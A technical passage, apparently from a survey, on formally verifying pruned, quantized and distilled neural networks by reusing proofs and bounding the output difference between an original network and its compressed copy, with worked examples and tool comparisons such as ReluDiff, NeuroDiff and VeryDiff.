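Das and colleagues explain much of this variation by counting jointly stable neurons, which keep a fixed state across most of the queries. If each query makes different neurons unstable, a template that contains all the queries must treat all of those neurons as unstable, and its bounds may be too loose to prove the property. A smaller template would still prove the property but would match fewer queries. But high joint stability does not guarantee matches. Some CIFAR-10 networks had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers but few matches there.

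Their tool, FastCert, therefore tests templates on 200 sample queries per image before the main run. It then chooses the layers and number of templates, or uses none if the predicted saving is too small. They compared it with a fixed policy from earlier work, which always places one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. The comparison covered 48 combinations of network, verifier and query generator, with up to 750,000 queries in each.

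FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average. Compared with using no templates, it ranged from 4% slower to 2.1 times as fast, and it gave no gain in 10 of the 48 combinations. Where templates could not help, the fixed policy slowed verification by about 10% on average, while FastCert slowed it by 1.6%.

The choice of layer can matter a lot. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the fixed policy matched 0.5% of queries and slowed verification by about 9%, while FastCert matched 88.7% and was 1.17 times as fast as verification without templates. But a high match rate does not guarantee a large speedup. On a convolutional MNIST network, FastCert matched 72% of queries but was only 1.06 times as fast, because templates worked only in the late layers.

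### Deciding whether to reuse a proof

Reuse is most promising when compression changes the weights only slightly, as with 16-bit quantization. Templates also need many related queries for each image to justify the time spent creating them. IVAN can save time on a single query if that query was hard enough to produce a large search tree. If the original network took only a second to verify, verifying the compressed one from scratch is simpler and may be faster.

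When any of the three methods fails, the result is lost time. Template reuse loses time when few templates survive the recheck or few queries match them. IVAN loses time when the verifier has to split many of the old leaves again, or when the old tree contains more cases than f′ needs. MUC-G4 loses time when many saved contradictions no longer hold and the solver has to search the cases they had ruled out. A trial on a small sample can reveal these problems before a long run, as long as the sample includes some hard queries.

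A team with spare hardware can also verify f′ from scratch in parallel with a run that reuses the original's proof work, and stop when either finishes. If the software is correct, a proof from either run is valid for f′.

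## Bounding the difference between two networks

A difference bound can help verify several properties in the same region, while reusing an old proof verifies only one property of f′ at a time. For the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and its pruned copy, the bound of 0.5 was easy to find by hand because the copy lacked only one neuron. In a larger network, compression may change thousands of weights, and each change affects every later layer.

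### ε-equivalence

Most tools take a limit ε from the user and try to prove that the difference stays below it. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define f and f′ as ε-equivalent on a region if

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in the region.

The bars denote a norm, which combines the differences in all the outputs into a single number. The maximum norm gives the largest of these differences. Under this norm, a digit classifier is ε-equivalent to its compressed copy if each of its ten scores always differs from the copy's by less than ε.

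A sensible ε depends on the scale of the outputs. ACAS Xu scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the usual ε is 0.05. Scores from MNIST networks typically lie between −10 and 10, and the usual ε is 1, which is also 5% of the range.

Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete, and so is deciding top-1 equivalence, which requires two classifiers to choose the same class. A single input can refute equivalence, and checking it takes one run of each network, but no known algorithm can confirm equivalence efficiently in every case. The problem is at least as hard as bounding the output of one network, because if f′ always outputs zero, the difference is f itself. Any method that is faster in practice has to use the similarity between f and f′.

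### Why separate bounds fail

The simplest approach is to bound each network's output separately and subtract the intervals. Paulsen and colleagues show why this is imprecise using f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The first output lies between −2.1 and 2.1 and the second between −2 and 2, so subtracting the intervals gives −4.1 to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The calculated interval is 41 times too wide because the subtraction allows the two networks to receive different inputs, such as x = 1 for f and x = −1 for f′.

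Keeping x as a symbol solves this case, since 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x. But adding a ReLU to each network brings the problem back. ReLU(2.1x) is not a single linear formula on this region, so a simple tool replaces it with the range 0 to 2.1, and ReLU(2x) with the range 0 to 2. Subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 2.1, although the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

A product network joins f and f′ into one network so that an ordinary verifier can compare them. Both halves receive the same input, and a final layer subtracts their outputs. If the verifier proves that the difference always lies between −ε and ε, the two networks are ε-equivalent. This works for any two networks with the same input and output dimensions, whatever their architecture.

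However, the verifier still approximates the ReLUs in each half separately, so it soon loses the relationship between the two halves' values. Paulsen and colleagues give an example with two inputs and four hidden neurons, in which f′ has the weights of f rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the two networks separately places f′(x) − f(x) between −25.76 and 22.93. The product network narrows this range only slightly, to between −21.36 and 19.13.

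They also compared a network with an exact copy of itself, so the difference was zero everywhere. On the product network, the verifier DeepPoly could not prove even this, and another verifier, ReluVal, timed out after several hours.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification bounds the difference between f and f′ at every layer, before errors from analyzing them separately can build up. It requires both networks to have the same number of layers, and it pairs each neuron in f with one in f′.

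Let v be the values that enter a layer of f, let v′ be the values that enter the same layer of f′, and let δ = v − v′. The weights and biases are W and b in f, and W′ and b′ in f′. After the linear part of the layer, the difference is (Wv + b) − (W′v′ + b′). Adding and subtracting W′v turns this into

(W − W′)v + W′δ + (b − b′).

The first term is the new difference from changed weights, the second carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the third is the new difference from changed biases. Both networks receive the same input, so δ starts at zero. If their weights and biases are identical, δ stays at zero through every layer, so one pass proves the networks equal. For the functions 2.1x and 2x, the formula directly gives a difference of 0.1x.

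The first term multiplies the change in the weights by the values in f, so the method also needs ordinary bounds on those values. A small change to a weight can have a large effect if the neuron feeding it has a large output.

Next comes the ReLU. Suppose a neuron in f has input z and its partner in f′ has input z′.

- If both neurons are active, the difference stays the same.
- If both are inactive, it becomes zero.
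- If only the neuron in f is active, it becomes z. If only its partner is active, it becomes −z′.
- If either neuron is unstable, the difference depends on the input, but it still lies between zero and z − z′.

The last rule holds because a ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers or reverses their order. If z is 0.1 greater than z′, then ReLU(z) exceeds ReLU(z′) by at least 0 and at most 0.1, however large the ranges of z and z′ are. For ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x), the difference therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The lower limit is slightly loose, but this interval is far tighter than −2 to 2.1.

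ReluDiff, a tool by Paulsen and colleagues, applies these steps with a few refinements. In their example with rounded weights, a single pass bounds f′(x) − f(x) between −0.53 and 6.81.

If the bound is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input in half and analyses each part. It chooses the input with the most influence on the difference, which may not be the one with the most influence on the output. In one of the paper's examples, x₁ has a greater effect on f, but the difference between the two networks depends mainly on x₂, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

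### Lining up a pruned network

Pruning whole neurons leaves f′ with narrower layers than f, so some neurons in f have no counterpart in f′. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaces each removed neuron with a dummy neuron whose incoming weights are all zero. The bias must also be zero, or the dummy neuron could output a nonzero constant. The padded network then computes the same function as the pruned one.

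For the two-neuron network with x between 0 and 1, the pruned copy ReLU(x) has a dummy second neuron added. The first neurons are identical, so only the second pair contributes to the difference, and the calculation gives the exact bound found earlier, 0 to 0.5.

The dummy neuron has to go in the position of the removed neuron. If it comes first instead, the method pairs ReLU(x) in f with the dummy neuron, and ReLU(x − 0.9) in f with ReLU(x) in f′. The same calculation then bounds the difference between −0.9 and 1.4, which is still correct but nearly three times as large as it needs to be. A pruning script should therefore record which neurons it removes.

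### How well ReluDiff and NeuroDiff work

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 properties of 49 networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and recognising human activity from phone sensors. In each case, f′ was a copy of f with its weights reduced from 32 bits to 16. With 30 minutes per property, ReluDiff proved 745. Using product networks, ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly 322.

On one ACAS Xu input region, ReluDiff handled all 42 networks in under a minute by dividing the region into about 66,000 pieces in total. ReluVal took more than six hours and over 66 million pieces, and left eight networks undecided. ReluDiff did worst on its largest MNIST network, which had 4,096 hidden neurons, proving only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by three grey levels.

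Cutting weights to 16 bits is a very mild form of compression, so these results provide little evidence about pruning. Each question also concerned only the target class's score, but the margin rule for classifiers needs a bound on every output.

ReluDiff also loses information at unstable neurons, because it replaces the difference there with bounds that don't depend on the input. NeuroDiff instead uses bounds that vary with the neuron's input and with the difference before the ReLU. It also represents some of these differences with new symbolic variables. Suppose a difference d lies between 0 and 1, and later layers compute 3d − 2d. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 3, but keeping d as a symbol gives 0 to 1.

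In an example similar to the earlier one, bounding each network separately places the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, and ReluDiff narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56. NeuroDiff's sloping limits give −1.97 to 1.42, and adding a named variable gives −1.65 to 1.18. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as ReluDiff and up to five times as accurate. NeuroDiff adds named variables selectively because each one takes extra computation, and adding one for every unstable neuron can reduce the benefit.

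### Quantized activations

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can compare f with a copy whose weights have been rounded, but many chips also round the values that pass between layers. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extends differential verification to networks that round both.

Rounding adds a new error at every layer. A low-precision integer also has a maximum value, which caps each neuron's output. As a result, a quantized neuron can behave in six ways over a region, compared with three for an ordinary ReLU, so the method has to handle 18 combinations instead of nine.

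In a small example, the largest error is 0.044 if only the weights are rounded and 0.067 if the values are rounded as well. An error bound of 0.05 proved for the first version would therefore not hold for the second. An engineer needs to know exactly what the chip rounds before relying on such a bound.

QEBVerif first tracks the difference through the layers. If the resulting bound is too loose, it translates both networks into a mixed-integer program and adds the bounds from the first step to help the solver. Zhang and colleagues describe the combination as sound and complete. They tested it on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits of precision. The mixed-integer step resolved many cases that the first step could not. For classifiers, QEBVerif again checks only the score of the predicted class.

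### Differential zonotopes

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes to track how neurons' values depend on one another. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. Neurons can share variables, which preserves the link between values that rise and fall together. At an unstable ReLU, VeryDiff adds a new variable to cover the approximation error.

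VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for f, one for f′ and one for their difference. Suppose it reaches ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x). Approximating each ReLU separately would give each its own error variable, and subtracting the results would place the difference between −1.05 and 1.1. VeryDiff's rule for two unstable neurons instead gives

0.05x + 0.05e,

where e is a new variable between −1 and 1. This lies between −0.1 and 0.1. It also still depends on x, so at x = 1 the difference can only lie between 0 and 0.1.

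If the final bounds are below ε, VeryDiff has proved ε-equivalence. Otherwise, it splits the region along one input and repeats the analysis on each half. It is not guaranteed to be complete because it splits only inputs, not neuron states.

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with general verifiers running on product networks. On ACAS Xu, f′ was missing 5% to 30% of f's neurons, and ε was 0.05. On MNIST, f had 200 hidden neurons, f′ was missing 5% of them, and ε was 1. Each tool had two minutes per question on one processor core.

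| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved equivalent | ACAS Xu, counterexample | MNIST, proved equivalent | MNIST, counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the 306 ACAS Xu questions. Half of them had counterexamples, even though Teuber and colleagues had excluded cases that failed at the centre of the input region. Removing neurons often changed a score by at least 5% of its range somewhere in the region.

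On MNIST, VeryDiff proved twice as many equivalences as α,β-CROWN but found fewer counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN benefits from the attacks it runs before its main search. A team could first search for counterexamples with an attack, then use VeryDiff on the questions that remain.

VeryDiff proved more properties than NeuroDiff on the easier task of bounding one output: 169 against 121 on ACAS Xu, and 457 against 410 on MNIST.

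A harder test used MNIST networks that were pruned of 21% or 51% of their weights and then trained further. Their accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's. Of 3,200 questions, VeryDiff proved equivalence on 484 and found counterexamples on 310, leaving about three quarters undecided. Near-identical accuracy therefore did not ensure ε-equivalence or make it easy to prove.

### Are specialised tools necessary?

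Early researchers of network equivalence dismissed product networks because the approximation errors in the two halves add up. Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged this view in 2024 with a method that runs α,β-CROWN on product networks. General verifiers had improved a great deal by then, and using one avoids building a separate tool. Teuber and colleagues respond that their experiments conclusively favour specialised tools when the two networks have similar weights.

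The best evidence for their view comes from switching off only the difference zonotope in VeryDiff. The number of proofs then fell from 352 to 23 on the MNIST networks with 5% of their neurons removed, and from 484 to 106 on the retrained networks.

On ACAS Xu, however, it fell only from 150 to 149. The networks there have only five inputs, so splitting the input region was apparently enough to make up for the looser bounds. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu must therefore come mostly from something other than tracking the difference.

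The comparison also put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage by running it without the graphics processors it normally uses. Its MNIST settings devoted 80% of the time to tightening the bounds on individual neurons, so Teuber and colleagues warn that their speedups on that benchmark may be exaggerated, though they consider the counts of solved questions reliable. The experiments do not show how the tools would compare if α,β-CROWN had its usual hardware. The case for tracking the difference is strong for proofs about similar networks with many inputs. Habeeb and Prabhakar's approach remains reasonable for networks with few inputs and for finding counterexamples.

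In tests on small classifiers of rice varieties, using a confidence-based form of equivalence, the speedup from differential verification also shrank as pruning and retraining changed the weights more. It was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Teuber and colleagues suggest making networks wider rather than deeper if a team plans to verify equivalence.

In 13 of the evaluated cases, Marabou reported a counterexample although every other tool proved equivalence. Running the reported input through f and f′ would expose such an error. Rounding is harder to deal with. Teuber and colleagues say that none of the available equivalence tools comes with a principled argument that it is sound in floating-point arithmetic. ReluDiff rounds its own bounds outwards, but this does not cover rounding errors in the networks when they run. The researchers left the 16-bit benchmarks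 out of their evaluation for this reason.

### Bounds for merged neurons

Some compression methods include an error bound. Ashok and colleagues record each neuron's output on a set of inputs and cluster neurons in the same layer whose outputs are similar. They keep one neuron from each cluster and add the others' outgoing weights to its own. If the neurons in a cluster have identical outputs on an input, merging them does not change the network's output on that input.

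Chau and colleagues replace a neuron with a weighted combination of several others. This can remove a neuron whose output is always twice another's, whereas clustering would treat the two as different. On MNIST networks with 400 or more neurons, their method removed 80% of the neurons without much loss of accuracy.

They also prove a limit on the resulting error. For a ReLU network, let w be the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix, and let r be the largest error from replacing a single neuron. Let h limit the extra weight that the remaining neurons take on. Then, with a = w + h and b = w·r, the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

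b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a),

where L is the number of layers, including the input and output layers. The formula comes from a simple recurrence, in which each layer multiplies the existing error by at most a and adds at most b.

Suppose w = 2, h = 1 and r = 0.015, so that a = 3 and b = 0.03. The error bound grows from 0.03 to 0.12, 0.39 and then 1.2 for a network with five layers, and reaches 98.4 for one with nine. For an MNIST network with scores between −10 and 10, a bound of 1.2 might be useful, but 98.4 is not.

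Norms are often larger than in this example. The norm here is the largest sum of absolute outgoing weights for any one neuron, so a neuron with 100 outgoing weights of 0.1 makes w at least 10. The bound is loose because it assumes every layer amplifies the error as much as its norm allows. Differential verification uses the actual weights, so errors with opposite signs can partly cancel.

A more serious problem is that measuring r on a dataset gives a limit that holds only for the inputs in that dataset, as with the error bound of Ashok and colleagues.

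Chau and colleagues found that, for some neurons, the replacement error on test images was larger than the maximum on the data used to build the smaller network, although typical errors were much smaller. A value of r measured on that data was therefore too low for some ordinary test images. To cover a whole region, a team would have to prove a limit on each neuron's replacement error there, for example with interval bounds.

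*TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2026) bounds the difference between the outputs of two networks with one hidden layer by comparing their weights, which requires no data. The bound holds for every input whose distance from zero is at most R. For a network with a single output, the method represents each hidden neuron as a vector of its incoming weights and bias, multiplied by the absolute value of its outgoing weight. It then groups similar vectors whose outgoing weights have the same sign and replaces each group with its sum.

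The difference between the two networks is then at most √(R² + 1) times a sum with one term per original neuron. Each term is the smaller of the length of the neuron's vector and the largest distance from any vector to the centre of its group. The bound is small if the neurons in each group are nearly identical.

In the two-neuron network, the vectors are (1, 0) and (5, −4.5). Their sum is (6, −4.5), so the merged network computes ReLU(6x − 4.5). For x between −1 and 1, the theorem bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs by about 5.7. The largest actual difference is 0.75, at x = 0.75. The bound is loose because the two neurons are not very similar.

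The factor √(R² + 1) also makes the bound harder to use for images. An MNIST image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can have a Euclidean norm of up to 28, so a bound for all such images multiplies the sum by about 28. Fotopoulos and colleagues compress much larger networks, including ImageNet classifiers, but they assess those networks by accuracy. Using the bound in a deep network would also require carrying the error from each compressed layer through the layers after it.

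### Distilled students

Distillation is the hardest case because a student's layers and neurons need not match its teacher's. Even if the two networks computed the same function, the term (W − W′)v could be about as large as the values, and tracking the difference would then be little better than bounding each network separately.

Product networks still work, since they require only that the two networks have the same input and output dimensions. NNEquiv, a 2021 tool by Teuber and colleagues, instead uses path enumeration, which divides the input region into pieces on which every neuron in both networks stays in one state. A linear program can then find the exact largest difference on each piece.

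The function g(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) can serve as a student of the two-neuron network f, with x between 0 and 1. The difference f(x) − g(x) is −0.5x from 0 to 0.9 and 4.5x − 4.5 from 0.9 to 1, so the largest gap is 0.45, at x = 0.9. Bounding each network's output separately would only show that the gap is at most 1.5, because both outputs range from 0 to 1.5. The exact calculation checks every linear piece, and in a large network the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

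The third option is to translate both networks into one mixed-integer program and solve for the largest difference between their outputs, as the tool MILPEquiv does. The program includes the unstable neurons of both networks, so a large teacher remains a problem even if the student is tiny.

Neither of the specialised tools, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, did well in Teuber and colleagues' tests on pruned networks. On ACAS Xu, NNEquiv proved 37 equivalences and MILPEquiv 16, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 121 using product networks. On MNIST, NNEquiv proved none, and MILPEquiv proved seven equivalences in the first 400 questions. The tests did not include distilled networks, but they suggest that a current general verifier on a product network is the best place to start.

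In *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues bounded the difference between a teacher network and a student with a different architecture. The teacher had three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the student had two layers of five. Both had two inputs, each between 0 and 0.5. Using a reachability tool, which computes a set containing every possible output, they obtained a bound of 0.107.

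Further distillation then lowered the bound by about 36%, to 0.069. The method finds inputs on which the two networks differ too much, adds corrected examples to the training data, retrains the student and recomputes the bound.

Chen and colleagues argue that distillation should reduce the bound because, under certain approximations, its training loss penalises the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. But training lowers the average loss over examples, while the bound depends on the worst input, so recomputing the bound after each round is essential. The teacher was a small, randomly constructed network, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work for a trained image classifier.

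## Carrying a proof from one network to the other

With a difference bound, a proof about one network can carry over to the other. If the outputs of f and f′ differ by at most d throughout a region, and f′ never exceeds c − d in that region, then f never exceeds c there.

For the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and its pruned copy f′, with d = 0.5, this rule proves the limit of 1.6 and correctly fails to prove 1.2. Both f′ and the difference peak at x = 1, so adding their maxima gives exactly the maximum of f. In most networks they peak at different inputs, and the sum is higher than the maximum of f.

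### When the rule misses a true property

Pruning the second term of f(x) = ReLU(1 − x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9), again for x between 0 and 1, leaves f′(x) = ReLU(1 − x). The pruned network has its maximum of 1 at x = 0, and the difference f − f′ has its maximum of 0.5 at x = 1, so the rule gives a limit of 1.5 for f. But f falls from 1 to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then rises only to 0.5, so its true maximum is 1. The rule therefore cannot prove a limit of 1.2, even though that limit holds.

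Splitting the region at 0.9 solves the problem. From 0 to 0.9, f′ is at most 1 and the difference is zero, so f is at most 1. From 0.9 to 1, f′ is at most 0.1 and the difference is at most 0.5, so f is at most 0.6. Both limits are below 1.2. A tool could also halve the region, without first finding where the removed neuron switches on. On the upper half, f′ and the difference are each at most 0.5, so f is again at most 1.

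A difference bound that varies with the input can do the same without a split. On this region, 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) is at most 0.5x. Adding 0.5x to 1 − x gives 1 − 0.5x, which is at most 1. A team whose tool produces such a bound should therefore keep the formula, not only its largest value.

### Classifiers need a lead of more than 2ε

For a classifier, the difference bound counts twice. Let ε be a bound on the change in every score. If f′ gives the correct class a score of s and a rival class a score of r, then in f the correct class leads by at least

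(s − ε) − (r + ε) = (s − r) − 2ε.

The correct class's lead in f′ must therefore be more than 2ε throughout the region. With ε = 1, scores of 6 and 3.5 in f′ are far enough apart, because f must give the correct class at least 5 and the rival at most 4.5. If the rival scored 4.5 in f′ instead, f could give the correct class 5 and the rival 5.5.

The version that Li and colleagues prove also works with incomplete verifiers. If a verifier can only show that the smallest lead of the pruned network lies between L and U, the smallest lead of the original lies between L − 2ε and U + 2ε. The theorem assumes the difference bound. The paper's main experiments test other parts of its method, so they do not show how often a real pruned network has a large enough lead.

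### Choosing the same class

Top-1 equivalence requires only that f and f′ choose the same class. ε-equivalence does not guarantee this. If f gives two classes scores of 0.1 and 0, and f′ gives them 0 and 0.1, each score differs by only 0.1, but the networks choose different classes. Top-1 equivalence does not guarantee ε-equivalence either, since multiplying every score by 10 never changes the class. Teuber and colleagues found MNIST cases where one property held and the other did not.

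The tool VeryDiff checks top-1 equivalence one pair of classes at a time. For classes k and j, it uses a linear program to bound how far the score of j can exceed that of k in f′ on inputs that f assigns to k. If the bound is zero or less for every pair, the networks are top-1 equivalent. Ten classes require 90 such programs. Each program can also constrain the two networks' outputs to differ by no more than the difference bound allows.

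That constraint did not help, although Teuber and colleagues initially expected it to. On the retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved top-1 equivalence for 1,401 of 2,400 questions when it tracked the difference and 1,433 when it did not. On the networks with 5% of their neurons removed, it proved 885 of 1,199 with tracking and 895 without. Tracking the difference also made VeryDiff slower on the typical question that both versions solved.

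This is because top-1 equivalence also covers inputs on which the top class in f has only a small lead. Suppose f scores class k 0.01 above the next class and ε is 0.1. The lead of k over that class in f′ could then be anything from −0.19 to 0.21, so the difference bound cannot rule out a change of class. Making ε smaller leaves the same problem for inputs with a smaller lead. If the top class has a clear lead everywhere in the region, the bound can help in principle, but verifying the two networks separately may be enough. Teuber and colleagues consider this a limitation of differential verification, whichever kind of bound a tool uses.

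### Agreement where the original is confident

They therefore propose a weaker property, in which f′ must choose the same class as f only where f is confident. Many classifiers convert their scores z₁, …, zₙ into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class i

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The confidences add up to 1. If class i has a confidence of at least δ, all its rivals together have at most 1 − δ, and so does each single rival. The ratio of e^(zᵢ) to e^(zⱼ) is then at least δ/(1 − δ) for every rival j. Taking logarithms gives

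zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

A confidence of 0.9 therefore means a lead of at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the 2ε rule, f′ must agree with f on all such inputs if ε is below about 1.1, so the usual ε of 1 for MNIST is small enough. A proof with ε = 1 covers every input on which f has a confidence of at least 0.881, and one with ε = 2 covers those with at least 0.983.

With more than two classes, the test on leads also admits some inputs below the confidence threshold. If one of ten classes leads each of the other nine by ln 9, its confidence is only 0.5. VeryDiff uses this test because it is linear. Its proofs remain sound because they cover every input above the threshold as well as some below it. However, it can report a counterexample on which f was not confident enough for the property to apply.

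Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Custom hardware there must filter the data before ordinary computers can process it, and a classifier for this job has to be small and fast. They trained four networks with 16 inputs and five classes, removed 10% to 50% of the hidden neurons, and briefly retrained the pruned networks. The input regions extended up to three standard deviations in each input, much larger than the usual neighbourhood of a single example. The confidence thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.9999999.

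Of 1,600 questions, 1,427 had genuine counterexamples. Some of the pruned networks had dropped from about 75% accuracy to below 40%, so many of these counterexamples are unsurprising. VeryDiff certified 77 of the remaining 173 within its ten-minute limit, and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On the questions that both tools certified, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 324.5×.

Tracking the difference explains only a small part of the gap in certified questions, since VeryDiff still certified 73 without it. The feature mattered more for speed, making VeryDiff up to 677 times faster at a threshold of 0.99. It also helped at the more useful thresholds. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff proved agreement at 0.9 in 300 seconds, but without the feature it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes. The three questions that it certified only without the feature all used a threshold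 of 0.9999999, which leaves very few inputs to check.

A guarantee at 0.9 does not cover inputs on which f is less confident, such as 85%, including inputs near the boundary between two classes, where compression is most likely to change the answer. The guarantee also does not establish that f is right. The original collider networks were wrong about a quarter of the time, and f′ must copy any mistake that f makes with enough confidence. Teuber and colleagues accept this because they treat the original network, including its confidence values, as a trusted reference.

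### Comparing the leads directly

The 2ε rule assumes that the correct class can lose ε on the same input where a rival gains ε. This is often too pessimistic. For example, if compression raises every score by 1, ε is 1, but no lead changes.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, bound the change in the lead itself. For a correct class i and a rival j, they calculate limits on

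(zᵢ − zⱼ in one network) − (zᵢ − zⱼ in the other)

over a region around an input. A 2024 version of the work called these quantities local relative safety margins, and the current version calls them local relative output margins. The method puts both networks into one linear program with a shared input and replaces each unstable ReLU with linear limits. It needs no matching of layers or neurons, so it also works for distilled students.

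If the lower limit is zero or more for every rival, the lead in the first network is never smaller than in the second. The first network is then correct wherever in the region the second is correct. This can hold even where neither network is robust, because the first network need not be correct on inputs that the second gets wrong.

A negative lower limit can still be useful. If the lead in f is never more than 0.7 below the lead in f′, then f is robust wherever f′ has a lead above 0.7. When the limit on the change in the lead is exact, this result is at least as good as the one from the 2ε rule, because the lead changes by at most 2ε.

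The next table shows how much precision the shared input adds. It gives the average width of the interval for the change in the lead when each pixel can change by up to 0.01. "Rewritten" networks come from the VNN method, which adjusts a network's weights to make it easier to verify.

| Compressed network | MNIST, networks analysed separately | MNIST, analysed together | Reduction, MNIST | Reduction, CIFAR-10 |
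|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 9.98 | 1.58 | 84% | 74% |
| Quantized | 10.36 | 1.33 | 87% | 75% |
| Rewritten | 9.49 | 4.05 | 57% | 31% |
| Distilled | 13.63 | 9.42 | 31% | 7% |

For the pruned MNIST networks, separate analysis showed only that the original network's lead was, on average, no more than 3.1 below the pruned network's. Joint analysis, which uses the fact that both networks receive the same input, gave narrower bounds and showed that the original's lead was on average at least 1.1 above the pruned network's.

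However, the test depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose f is a copy of f′ with every score doubled, and the correct class always leads in both. The two networks make identical decisions, but the leads in f are twice as large, so the test proves that f is correct whenever f′ is but fails to prove the reverse, which is also true. Baninajjar and colleagues note that their condition is stronger than necessary and suggest an alternative that requires a positive lead in one network only on inputs where the other has one.

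Very similar networks can also fail the test, because the lead rises slightly on some inputs and falls slightly on others. For the quantized MNIST networks in the table, the average limits were −0.65 and 0.68, so neither network had the larger lead on every input. In that case, adding the lower limit to a proved lead works better, as in the example with 0.7.

### Why not verify the original directly?

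A sound difference bound requires an analysis of both f and f′. One objection is that anyone who can analyse f well enough to bound the difference could verify f directly, without using f′. The objection is strongest for product networks, which contain all of f as well as f′. It also applies to repeated splitting, since dividing the region into ever smaller pieces can amount to verifying f.

A rough analysis of f can be enough to give a good bound on the difference between f and f′. Suppose a neuron's output never exceeds 10, but a quick calculation gives a limit of 20. If the next layer multiplies that output by a weight of 1, the error adds 10 to a direct bound on f. Differential verification multiplies the limit by the change in the weight instead, so if compression changed the weight by 0.01, the error adds only 0.1 to the difference bound. The verifier can then save its slow case splits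 for f′.

This works only if the weights of f′ stay close to those of f. On the rice classifiers, tracking the difference gave VeryDiff a median speedup of more than 100 times when the absolute weight differences added up to less than 20. The speedup was much smaller for totals above 100. Tracking the difference also raised the number of certified questions from 200 to 236 for networks that Teuber and colleagues had only pruned, and from 339 to 347 for networks they had pruned and retrained.

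f′ must be easier to verify than f as well as close to it. Rounding weights to 16 bits keeps the networks very close, but f′ then has as many neurons as f and may be just as hard to verify. Removing half the neurons makes f′ easier to verify but makes the difference between the networks harder to bound. The small gains in the table for a distilled student suggest that it has little similarity to f that a joint analysis can use. The objection is therefore hard to answer for the kinds of compression that shrink a network most.

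The detour is easier to justify when the same bound is used many times. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) checks a neural network that controls a car's speed while the car in front brakes. The controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.01 seconds, so verifying three seconds of driving takes 300 steps. Each step bounds the controller's output, then calculates where the two cars could be. Xiang and Shao replace a controller with five layers of 20 neurons by one with two layers of five. They use a product network to bound the difference between the two controllers' outputs once, at 1.0234, and widen the small controller's output range to allow for it at every step.

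This cut the time for all 300 steps from 12.355 seconds to 1.099. The second figure appears to leave out the time spent computing the difference bound. If that took a minute, the total time saved would exceed it on the sixth run. The bound would also have to hold for every input the controller could receive during those runs.

The calculation contains an error, though. Xiang and Shao define the difference bound as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs, but widen the small controller's range by only half that distance in each direction. If the small controller always outputs 0 and the other network always outputs 1, the distance is 1. Widening by half gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, which excludes 1. The timings still show how reuse saves work, but the safety result needs a new calculation with the full bound.

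Few other published studies compare verifying a smaller network and transferring the proof with verifying the original directly. In the DeepAbstract experiment, the indirect route cut verification time by a quarter, but the link between the networks was based on sampled inputs. Someone who needs to verify one property of one network should probably try a current verifier on the original first.

### From the original to the compressed network

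A proof about f can also transfer to f′. If f never exceeds c − d and the outputs differ by at most d, then f′ never exceeds c. The 2ε rule also works in this direction.

The circularity objection is weaker here because the team has already verified f. The team could still verify f′ directly, which is often simpler for a single property. A difference bound is more attractive if the team has proved many properties of f in the same region, since one bound may transfer all of them to f′. A difference bound also helps if nobody can specify exactly what the network should do. Teuber and colleagues point out that such specifications are difficult to write, while "behaves like the network we already trust" is comparatively easy to formalise.

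The old proof must include a margin. A record that f is robust on some region shows only that the correct class always leads there, perhaps by a tiny amount, which is not enough for any useful ε. A team that expects to compress its network later should therefore compute and save the largest lead the verifier can prove.

It should also save both ends of the difference interval. In the original two-neuron example, f(x) − f′(x) lies between 0 and 0.5. To carry an upper limit from f′ to f, we add the upper end, 0.5. The lower end matters in the other direction. Since f′ never exceeds f, a proof that f stays below 1.6 also shows that f′ does. Using 0.5 in both directions would give f′ the weaker limit of 2.1.

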